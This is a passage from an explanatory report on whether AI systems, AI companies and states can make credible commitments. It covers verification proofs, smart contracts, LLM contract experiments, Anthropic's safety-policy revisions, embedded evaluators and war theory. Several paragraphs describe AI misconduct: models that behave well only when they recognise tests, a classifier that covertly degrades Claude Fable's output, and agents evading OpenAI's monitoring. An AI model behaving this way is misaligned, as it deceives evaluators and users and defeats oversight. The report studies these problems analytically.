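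However, errors that affect less than half of the calculation, or less than half of the generated tokens, can go unnoticed. That may be acceptable to a customer who wants to know whether a provider is saving money with a cheaper model, but it is a serious gap for a commitment, which may depend entirely on a single word such as "cooperate". Lowering the threshold to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much work per proof, and one altered word in a long reply could still escape detection.

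A proof of this kind also comes after the reply. It shows that a particular model produced the reply, but the owner can still use another model next time or ignore the model's decision. Suppose an agent has promised to pay for a delivery that meets certain conditions. The owner could deposit the money with a third party that pays only on receiving a valid proof that the agreed model approved the delivery. The owner could still block payment by never running the model, so the agreement would need a deadline after which the seller gets the money anyway.

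### Predicting what the model will do

Knowing which model is running helps only if the other side can predict its behaviour. Interpretability research tries to explain how trained networks reach their decisions. Leskelä, drawing on research up to 2020, distinguishes between building models that are easier to understand and analysing finished ones to find which features of the data shaped their decisions.

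Designing a model to be understandable may make it less capable, which is a serious drawback when rivals are competing. Some researchers think the loss is small, because many different models can usually do the same task and some are likely to be simple. Leskelä doubts that this extends to general intelligence. Dividing an agent into separate modules may not help much either, since the agent could use trustworthy modules in underhand ways.

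Predicting a decision in a hostile negotiation is also harder than explaining one, because the agent has reason to hide its intentions and may be more capable than its inspector. Even an agent that rebuilt itself to be perfectly readable might have secretly changed something in its surroundings first, so the inspector would have to check the agent's past as well as its present design.

Another approach is to train a new agent for one negotiation while the other side watches. Leskelä suggests this because a delegate with unusual incentives may be no easier to verify than its principal if it is equally complex. The observer could check the training data and rewards for anything that encourages reneging. A developer that wants to keep its data secret might instead use a zero-knowledge proof of training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) timed such proofs on a sample of 512 tokens. They took 16 seconds for a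 model with 125 million parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, so the time grew much more slowly than model size. But 512 tokens is a tiny fraction of the text used to train a large model.

A delegate trained in the open may still behave unexpectedly in situations its training did not cover. It may also be unable to carry out the agreement alone. For example, if it promises to share a resource, a more general agent may have to hand the resource over, and the other side did not watch that agent's training.

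Developers can also publish a written specification of how a model should behave and let outsiders audit the model against it. This takes little effort, and ordinary language can express nearly any commitment. However, the specification only shows what the developer intends, and other software may intervene when the model is in use. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic disclosed in a document published with the model in June 2026 that a separate classifier would look for people using Fable to develop frontier language models. If it detected this, the quality of Fable's work would drop without the user being told. Someone who had studied only the model would have missed this arrangement. Forethought argues that companies should take guarantees about what happens when a model runs as seriously as they take its specification.

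Audits also rely on behavioural tests, which are weaker evidence if the model can recognise them. Suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be reliable or to be an opportunist that behaves well only when it recognises a test. If an opportunist would recognise half of the tests, ten good results in a row raise the observer's confidence that the model is reliable from 50% to 99.9%. If it would recognise 90% of them, confidence rises to only 74%. If it would recognise all of them, confidence stays at 50%.

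Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Good test results alone can't establish that a model that suspects a test will behave the same way when the stakes are real, though it may well do so.

### Smart contracts and how people attack them

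A smart contract can take the final step out of the agent's control. The agent deposits money with a program on a public blockchain, and the program pays the money to someone else if the agent reneges. Anyone can read the program, and this method works for AI systems of any design. In the threat game, a deposit above 1 would be enough.

Smart contracts may suit threats as well as promises, because no judge can refuse to enforce a blockchain program. Leskelä points out that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract to kill the hostages, and expects simple automatic mechanisms to be better suited to destructive threats than to complex trade agreements.

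The program can respond only to information that reaches the blockchain. It can easily check whether a payment arrived, but it needs a report from a sensor or a witness to tell whether a robot pressed a button. If that report is false, the money goes to the wrong party.

People also attack these devices for profit. On a blockchain, an operator decides the order in which transactions take effect. Sun and colleagues explain that the operator can read a pending transaction, work out its effects and insert another one just ahead of it. For example, an operator who sees a large order to buy an asset can buy first and sell at a higher price. When two sides are racing to commit, an operator could use the same power to make itself the Stackelberg leader. An attacker could also overload the network so that a rival's commitment never arrives.

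Intermediaries can take bribes too. In the crossing example, a fair signal gives each car 4.33 on average. A car gets 7 when it goes fast and the other stops, so its owner would pay up to 2.67 for a signal rigged to produce that result. The other owner could not prove the rigging from one crossing, because a fair signal produces the same result a third of the time. Ten such results in a row would happen by chance only about 1 time in 59,000, so repeated rigging is easier to detect, and this kind of cheating is most dangerous in a single high-stakes decision.

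Most commitment devices on blockchains detect violations and punish them afterwards, because making violations impossible would be more expensive. A deposit large enough to deter ordinary violations can fail when breaking the commitment offers an unusually large gain. Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 incident in which someone exploited such an imbalance, causing a $20 million loss. Privacy technology could hide commitments from operators until they take effect, but it may slow the system down and limit what contracts can express.

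### A jointly built arbitrator

AI systems that cannot understand each other might build a more powerful system that can understand them all. In Leskelä's proposal, this system would act as an arbitrator, judging only whether an agent means to keep its commitments and leaving enforcement to others. If several agents of similar ability built the arbitrator together, each could make sure that no other agent had biased it. People at AI companies could also set one up in advance, or an agent that others already trust could offer to arbitrate.

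An arbitrator could assess many kinds of commitment by many kinds of agent, so it does well on two of Leskelä's tests. But even simple brains are hard to understand. Researchers have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still understand little of how they work together, and a human brain has billions. An arbitrator might therefore need far more computing power than the agents it judges, and would have to keep growing as they improved. It would probably also have to look for clues in an agent's history and for small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

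The agents would pay for the arbitrator only if their agreements were worth more than it cost. Leskelä suggests they might need it only until they had made their most valuable commitments. The builders could also design it not to vouch for threats, since extortion destroys value on average. But users would find it hard to inspect a running system far more capable than they are, so they would have to trust that the safeguards they built into it still worked.

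### Committing to forget

AI systems may be able to commit to forgetting something, which people cannot do. Schlegel and Sun propose running an agent in a trusted execution environment that verifiably deletes what the agent has learned. This could solve a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow identified in the sale of information. A buyer wants to see a secret before paying for it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. An AI agent could inspect the secret for the buyer inside this environment and forget it if the buyer declined to pay.

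Forgetting can also replace a commitment to keep prices steady. Suppose a shop sells the same product to the same customer on two days. The customer values it at some amount between 0 and 1, the same on both days, and the shop considers every amount equally likely. If the shop remembers the customer, it charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second day, it charges 0.6 if the customer bought on the first day and 0.3 if not.

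The customer anticipates this. Buying on both days is worthwhile only if they value the product at 0.6 or more. A customer who values it at 0.5, for example, would gain 0.2 by buying on the first day but would then face too high a price on the second, so waiting is just as good.

In equilibrium, such customers wait. The shop therefore sells on both days to the 40% of customers who value the product above 0.6, earning 0.9 from each. It sells only on the second day to the 30% who value it between 0.3 and 0.6, earning 0.3 from each. Its average revenue is 0.36 + 0.09 = 0.45.

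A shop that visibly forgets its customers charges 0.5 on both days. Half of them buy each day, because the shop can't use a purchase against them later, and revenue over the two days averages 0.5 per customer.

The same ability can weaken threats. Schlegel and Sun imagine a gang that extorts a different business each day and kills owners who offer too little, to frighten later victims. One owner who forgets the gang's record gains nothing, because the gang still wants to frighten the others. If all the owners visibly forget the record, violence no longer builds a reputation. In the resulting equilibrium, the owners offer little and the gang accepts.

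Forgetting can also help an aggressive bargainer. A buyer who offers $4,000 for a $10,000 rug, and who keeps forgetting how long the haggling has lasted, never becomes more willing to give in. Schlegel and Sun construct an equilibrium in which the seller concedes to such a buyer.

This works only if no other copy of the information exists. The sealed area can delete only what it contains, and a weakness in the hardware could let the owner save a copy before the deletion. The agent's decision may also reveal something, since a refusal to buy suggests the secret was not worth the price.

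### Language models with commitment devices

Several experiments have tested whether language models can use commitment devices. In *Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 agents could propose contracts that required anyone who acted selfishly to pay the others. If the others accepted a contract, software enforced the payments.

| Game | Average payoff without contracts | Average payoff with contracts |
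|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10 | 30 |
| Public goods | 12 | 16.8 |
| Harvest | 2.58 | 3.43 |

The figure of 30 for the Prisoner's Dilemma looks wrong. In the sample transcript, two shops get $20 each if both cooperate and $10 each if both defect, so cooperation could only double the average. But GPT-4's reasoning in that transcript was sound. A shop that defected against a cooperator would get $30, a gain of $10, and GPT-4 proposed a penalty of $15, which is more than that gain.

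In the public goods game, each agent could invest up to $100 in a shared fund that grew by 20% and was divided equally. All the agents invested the full amount in 80% of runs. In one run, an agent rejected the contracts and invested nothing, and others began to copy it. GPT-4 did not always set a large enough penalty. In another sample transcript, it suggested $50. The reported totals imply that there were five investors, so an agent that withheld $100 would lose only $24 from its share of the fund. It would gain $76 overall and still be $26 ahead after paying the penalty.

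Harvest was a harder game, in which four agents moved around a grid collecting apples that grew back faster when other apples were nearby. With contracts that penalized agents for picking isolated apples, the supply lasted 18 rounds on average instead of 13. But GPT-4 agents sometimes accepted these contracts, then broke them and took the penalty. They did worse when they could choose more of the terms, such as whom to include and how long a contract would last.

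Newer models seem better at designing contracts. In the comparison by Tewolde and colleagues, contracts raised payoffs more than repetition or reputation did. The models wrote the proposed contracts and voted on them. In most of the games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and one good proposal was often enough to get the whole group to cooperate.

The gains were uneven because contracts can transfer payoffs from one player to another. On the scale where 100% means everyone cooperates, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues observe that Claude was sometimes too generous. So a model that can use a commitment device may still agree to poor terms.

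In both experiments the researchers guaranteed enforcement, so no agent had to prove which model it was or that its owner would respect the result. The findings show that language models can often use a working commitment device well, but not that they could build one a suspicious rival would accept.

### Would AI systems be more credible than people?

An AI system can give the other side an exact copy of itself to question thousands of times, whereas nobody can rerun a person's decision. If the copy couldn't tell it was being tested, its answers would be strong evidence of what the system will do. Sharing a copy is also dangerous, because a rival could use it to search for the lowest offer the system would accept. Zero-knowledge proofs and sealed hardware reduce this risk by letting the owner show which model is running without handing it over.

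AI systems might also redesign themselves to be easier to understand. Leskelä describes a possible future in which early systems are more capable than people in other ways but poor at making commitments. In this scenario, their successors become more transparent because transparency brings better agreements. But a system that can rewrite itself to keep a promise may later be able to undo the change, so the other side would need evidence that the change was permanent.

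Leskelä thinks people could be much better at establishing credibility than independently trained AI systems. People share an evolutionary history and are well adapted to judging each other, while AI systems trained in different ways may have little in common. AI systems also lack involuntary signals such as visible anger.

How well an AI agent can prove what it will do probably depends on how much it has to promise. A small agent with one narrow task can run in sealed hardware, and the other side can examine its training and test it in most of the situations it will face. A general agent that promises to keep the peace for years will meet situations that nobody tested. Its owner can also replace it or switch it off, and no evidence about the model itself can rule that out.

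## Whether AI companies can bind themselves to safety pledges

A company can retrain, replace or switch off its AI systems, so anyone who relies on a system's promises also has to ask whether the company will keep its own. Developers have promised to test their models, to protect them from theft and, in some cases, to stop building more powerful ones if they can't make them safe. They have tried to back these promises with written policies, unusual ownership structures, outside evaluators and calls for legislation. How far these measures bind a company depends on exactly what it has promised, who would notice a breach, who can undo the promise and what the company would lose by breaking it.

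### Public pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, for example, to have independent experts help test models before release and to guard unreleased model weights. Nine more companies joined over the following year. Most of the commitments had no deadline or measurable standard, and breaking them carried no penalty beyond bad publicity.

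In 2025 Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, since it may have good reason to keep its defences secret. But outsiders can't rely on protection they have no evidence of, so the scores are better evidence of how credible the pledges are than of whether companies kept them.

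At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework by February 2025 and set thresholds beyond which risks would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Anyone could check whether a company had published its framework. A February 2025 list from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes policies from Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

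AI companies set the thresholds in their own safety frameworks, so a company can comply fully with a framework that requires little. In 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure how thorough the promises are, not whether the companies kept them.

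### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched more dangerous capabilities with stricter safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central promise that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind.

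Some people understood Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as binding. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 forum post about the policy's revision, recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. This refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. One executive justified this by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace, though it says this situation has not yet arisen. It now separates plans it expects to carry out whatever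 others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not commit to following alone.

The policy's change log records a series of revisions.

| Date | Some of the changes |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Replaces fixed tests with a general argument that a model is far enough from dangerous thresholds |
| March 2025 | Drops the promise to define each level's tests before building models at the level below |
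| May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must withstand |
| February 2026 | Rewrites the whole policy, without the promise to pause |
| April 2026 | Lets an independent trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| July 2026 | Revises the threshold for AI that automates AI research |

The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to need ASL-3 protections. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that the main dangers at this level did not depend on theft. That may be right, but when a company narrows a duty just before it applies, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or avoiding the duty. The promise dropped in March would also have applied to this release. Obsolete reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*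 that Anthropic had not published the detailed warning-sign tests for ASL-4 that it had promised to define first. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision.

Nobody outside Anthropic has to agree to a change in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose it, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. The company can therefore release itself from a commitment, whereas Schelling's house buyer at least had to persuade the person holding the bet. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that openly dropping a commitment shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. Openness helps outsiders trust the remaining promises. But a company that can always revise a promise before breaking it never has to break one, so a clean record of compliance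 is weak evidence that its promises constrain it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced the pause with three promises about competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
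- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, it will delay as needed until it at least matches their precautions.
- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not promise to.

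In April 2025, OpenAI similarly said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to acknowledge the change publicly.

A company's promise to pause can be more believable if it applies only when rivals pause too. Few rivals would believe a promise to pause even if they raced ahead, and a rival that did believe it would have no reason to slow down, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section. If the company pauses only when its rival does, a rival that races gets a payoff of 0 in that game instead of 3.

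The rival still has to believe that the company will pause. If it thinks the company will pause with probability *q*, its expected payoff from pausing is 2*q* − (1 − *q*), or 3*q* − 1, so it should pause if *q* is above one third. But if pausing alone would be a disaster worth −10 to the rival, *q* has to be above five sixths. A company that is more afraid of falling behind therefore needs stronger evidence that its rivals will pause.

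An escape clause weakens that evidence when the company it benefits also decides whether it applies. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in and will have to use its judgment. Two companies that each promise to match the other's precautions also face the problem that Kalai and colleagues identified, because they keep their promises whether both are careful or both are careless.

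The threshold itself is open to dispute. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive price, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the pace of progress in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In November 2026 METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold already looked crossed. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have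 crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic had revised this threshold in July and conceded that it was hard to define in practice. Even if the company agreed that a model had crossed it, neither promise to delay would apply unless Anthropic had a clear lead or all relevant rivals were demonstrably careful. Schelling warned that both sides will interpret a vague trigger leniently when the time comes, and here Anthropic alone interprets it.

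### The case for keeping flexibility

In December 2024, Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic soon afterwards, argued for revisable promises in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He argued that research on AI risk could take decades to mature, while AI development would continue in the meantime. Companies should therefore publish rough "if-then" commitments early, find their flaws and improve them. On this view, critics should focus less on a framework's rigor and more on how often the company revises it and whether it resolves the questions it has left open.

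Anthropic's early experience gives some support to the argument that safety pledges should be revisable. In 2023 it treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but a year later it concluded that the capability level it had chosen did not justify them. It also found that assessing models every three months led its teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones. An unchangeable pledge would have kept both mistakes in place.

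If a company can change its safety rules to correct mistakes, it can also drop rules that are worth keeping. A notice period would partly solve this problem. If changes took effect only six months after publication, the company could still fix its mistakes, but it could not escape a duty that was about to apply. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. Changes could also require the consent of someone who gains nothing from the company winning the AI race.

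### Ownership and control

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to be such a body. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock, and they elect a majority of the board. Fortune described the arrangement in October 2026 in a report on Anthropic's IPO filing. A single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of those directors. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends if the holding company has fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

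This structure shields the company from outside shareholders who might want faster releases, but it does much less to bind the founders. The trust's power has no end date, but when Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule still applies and the founders' shares count in such a vote, the founders could block any change they disliked and supply most of the votes for one they wanted.

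The trust also has little direct say over the safety policy, because the board must consult it about changes but does not need its approval. Anthropic does need the trust's approval when it picks outside reviewers for its risk reports. Both the trust and the board must approve when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' systems pose similar risks. Beyond that, the trust's main remedy is to replace directors.

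OpenAI's history suggests that a board's power to dismiss a chief executive is hard to use. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors responsible were on their way out. The directors said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, so this was not a clear test of a safety promise. But their full legal authority to dismiss him did not keep him out once the staff were ready to leave.

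### Letting evaluators in

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that leading AI companies give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and laptops. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Amodei committed Anthropic to this unilaterally, and Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. If the companies keep this promise, outsiders would be able to see breaches, which they rarely could under the earlier pledges.

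By mid-October six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They did not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

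Redactions can weaken outside assessments. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details could help other developers go faster. The study began before Amodei's promise and was separate from it, but embedded evaluators will probably face the same conflict, because evidence about how quickly AI is improving is also commercially valuable.

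METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance of a serious problem, which evaluators would certainly find if it existed. If the company can delete the finding without trace and always would, a clean report leaves the chance at 20%. If the evaluators can say that the company removed something important, a clean report without such a notice lowers the chance to zero.

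Evaluators did not have this right in a pilot at OpenAI in July and August, before Altman's promise. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents, and they found several ways for agents to avoid monitoring. CNA reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose any removals. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

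In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes what the companies have done but judges that they have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised. The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that a group of evaluators had argued against such ties in an open letter. The evaluator METR has its own funding, with about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026, but it still needs the companies to give it access.

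Even a fully independent evaluator can only report what it finds. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", such as a duty for companies to fix the problems evaluators identify. A company can also withdraw an evaluator's access, and the main consequence would be damage to its reputation.

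### Asking to be regulated

A company whose promises nobody believes may want a law that would punish it for breaking them. A large enough fine for racing would work like a penalty for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Because the fine would apply to every company, all of them could gain from it without any of them ever paying it. If one company arranged the same penalty only for itself, it would pause while its rivals raced.

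Amodei has asked for progressively stricter rules. In June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Amodei called for mandatory testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. On 30 November Amodei outlined possible legislation in more detail. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists its main elements:

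- risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally
- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- evaluators embedded in the companies
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to build its successor
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic already imposes a wait of this kind on itself, but it lasts only 14 days and exempts safety work. One would expect this difference from a company that will accept a longer delay if its rivals must too. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" when leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Fearon's terms, this is closer to sinking a cost than to tying one's hands. It is evidence that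 the company will give up something for safety, but it doesn't prevent it from going faster next time.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit, Axios reported in December 2026. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, similarly objected that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition, and that Amodei had not explained who would keep the regulators in check.

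A company might ask for regulation to shut out competitors or to make a believable commitment to slow down, so its motive can't be inferred from the request alone. The specific rules it asks for are better evidence. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies that comply with the rules to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that sought only protection from competitors would more likely ask for the opposite. This evidence is not conclusive, however, because a large company can bear both burdens more easily than a small one.

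The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, addresses part of Sacks's objection by exempting smaller companies from its strictest duties. These duties would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. These developers would have to hire licensed organisations to judge whether their safety frameworks are adequate. Amuse on X, an opinion newsletter, warns in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that a shortage of licensed assessors could still keep competitors out.

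A law that only makes companies follow their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to promise less, which is why judging the frameworks' adequacy matters. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Anthropic wrote a separate document to meet this requirement, so it could breach its more ambitious voluntary policy without necessarily breaking the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $5 billion. A company under pressure to release a model could easily gain more than that by breaking its pledge.

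Companies might instead sign a contract with each other to slow down. But US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could count as one. A court might then refuse to enforce the contract and penalise the companies for signing it. Amodei has proposed government waivers for safety agreements. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, objects that a small group of companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. That is true of precautions a company will take alone, but it doesn't help with those it will take only if its rivals do.

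Congress may not pass a strong law soon. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding regulation, and overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. A law that did pass would be durable because a later Congress would face the same hurdles to repeal it, whereas Anthropic's board can change the company's policy at any meeting. A US law still would not bind developers in China, and Amodei argues against a full pause partly because he fears an authoritarian state would build the most powerful systems first.

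## Restraint between rivals when power is shifting

No court can enforce an agreement on AI between the United States and China. Each would have to believe that the other would choose to keep its word, even if AI later makes one of them much stronger. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly as a cause of war.

War destroys resources, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why they sometimes fail. One reason is that each side has private information about its own strength or resolve, which it would rather hide or exaggerate. A second is that the two sides may be unable to commit to the settlement. A state that expects to grow stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but it will have little reason to keep that promise later. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight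 now, while it still has a good chance of winning.

### A pie, a war and a change in the odds

Suppose a declining state and a rising state divide a pie worth 100 every year. If they fought this year, the declining state would win with probability 70%. From next year on, that probability falls to 30%. War permanently destroys a fifth of the pie, and the winner takes the remaining 80 every year. With a discount factor of 0.9, an income of 1 a year forever is worth 10.

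| Outcome | Total value to declining state | Total value to rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 560 | 240 |
| Permanent 60–40 split | 600 | 400 |
| Declining state takes everything this year, rising state uses its strength from next year | 496 | 504 |

Both states prefer the 60–40 split to war. But from next year the rising state could expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 a year from fighting, so it would no longer accept 40. The declining state would then keep at most 44 a year. Even if it got all 100 this year, its total would be only 100 + 0.9 × 440 = 496, so it does better to fight now, with an expected total of 560.

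Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition. If both states are very patient, they fight when

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where Δ is the shift in the odds and *d* is the share of the pie that war destroys. Here 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is more than 0.2. Any sudden shift of more than 25 percentage points would be enough.

The speed of the shift matters as well as its size. If the same change came in three equal yearly steps, the declining state could take the whole pie for three years before settling for 44 a year. That would be worth about 592 in total, so the state would keep the peace.

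Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not expect an attack. The problem arises even though each side knows exactly what the other wants. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Austria could not have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon claims only that this problem made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

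A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. If the rising state in the example could limit its chance of winning to 50%, the declining state could keep 60 a year and would not fight. The rising state would get at least 360 in total, compared with 240 from war. Fearon sees this logic in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

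A large advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose whichever state attacks first wins 65% of the time. Each could then expect 0.65 × 80 = 52 from attacking first, and no division of 100 gives both of them 52. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot from behind. Repeated dealings don't help, because the one who is killed can't retaliate.

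### Whether AI could shift power that far

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that there is a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem.

Fearon is more doubtful. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by several experts, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most tasks, would not let a state safely attack a well-prepared nuclear power. This is because nobody could test a disarming strike in advance, and the defender could use decoys or move its weapons at random. If he is right, AGI would shift the odds between nuclear powers only slightly.

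Leaders may still believe it is large. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do. In the pie example, the declining state attacks if it expects a 40-point shift, even if that expectation is wrong.

A state could also try to stop the shift without going to war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, and that fear of sabotage would deter such bids. If sabotage kept the odds in the example at 70–30, the declining state could keep 76 a year instead of 44, so its threat of sabotage would be credible without any extra commitment. But the sabotage would have to work without starting a wider war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor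 China has adequate means of carrying it out short of nuclear weapons.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic than either side of that argument. In its single-round model, the two countries sabotage each other, though both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. Adding breakthrough weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding a growing danger to everyone, such as misuse or loss of control.

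### Cheating in secret

Two states that agree to slow AI development are in much the same position as players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation required a discount factor of at least 1/3. That figure applies when each player sees a betrayal as soon as it happens. But a state might train a forbidden model in a hidden facility, and its rival might not find out right away.

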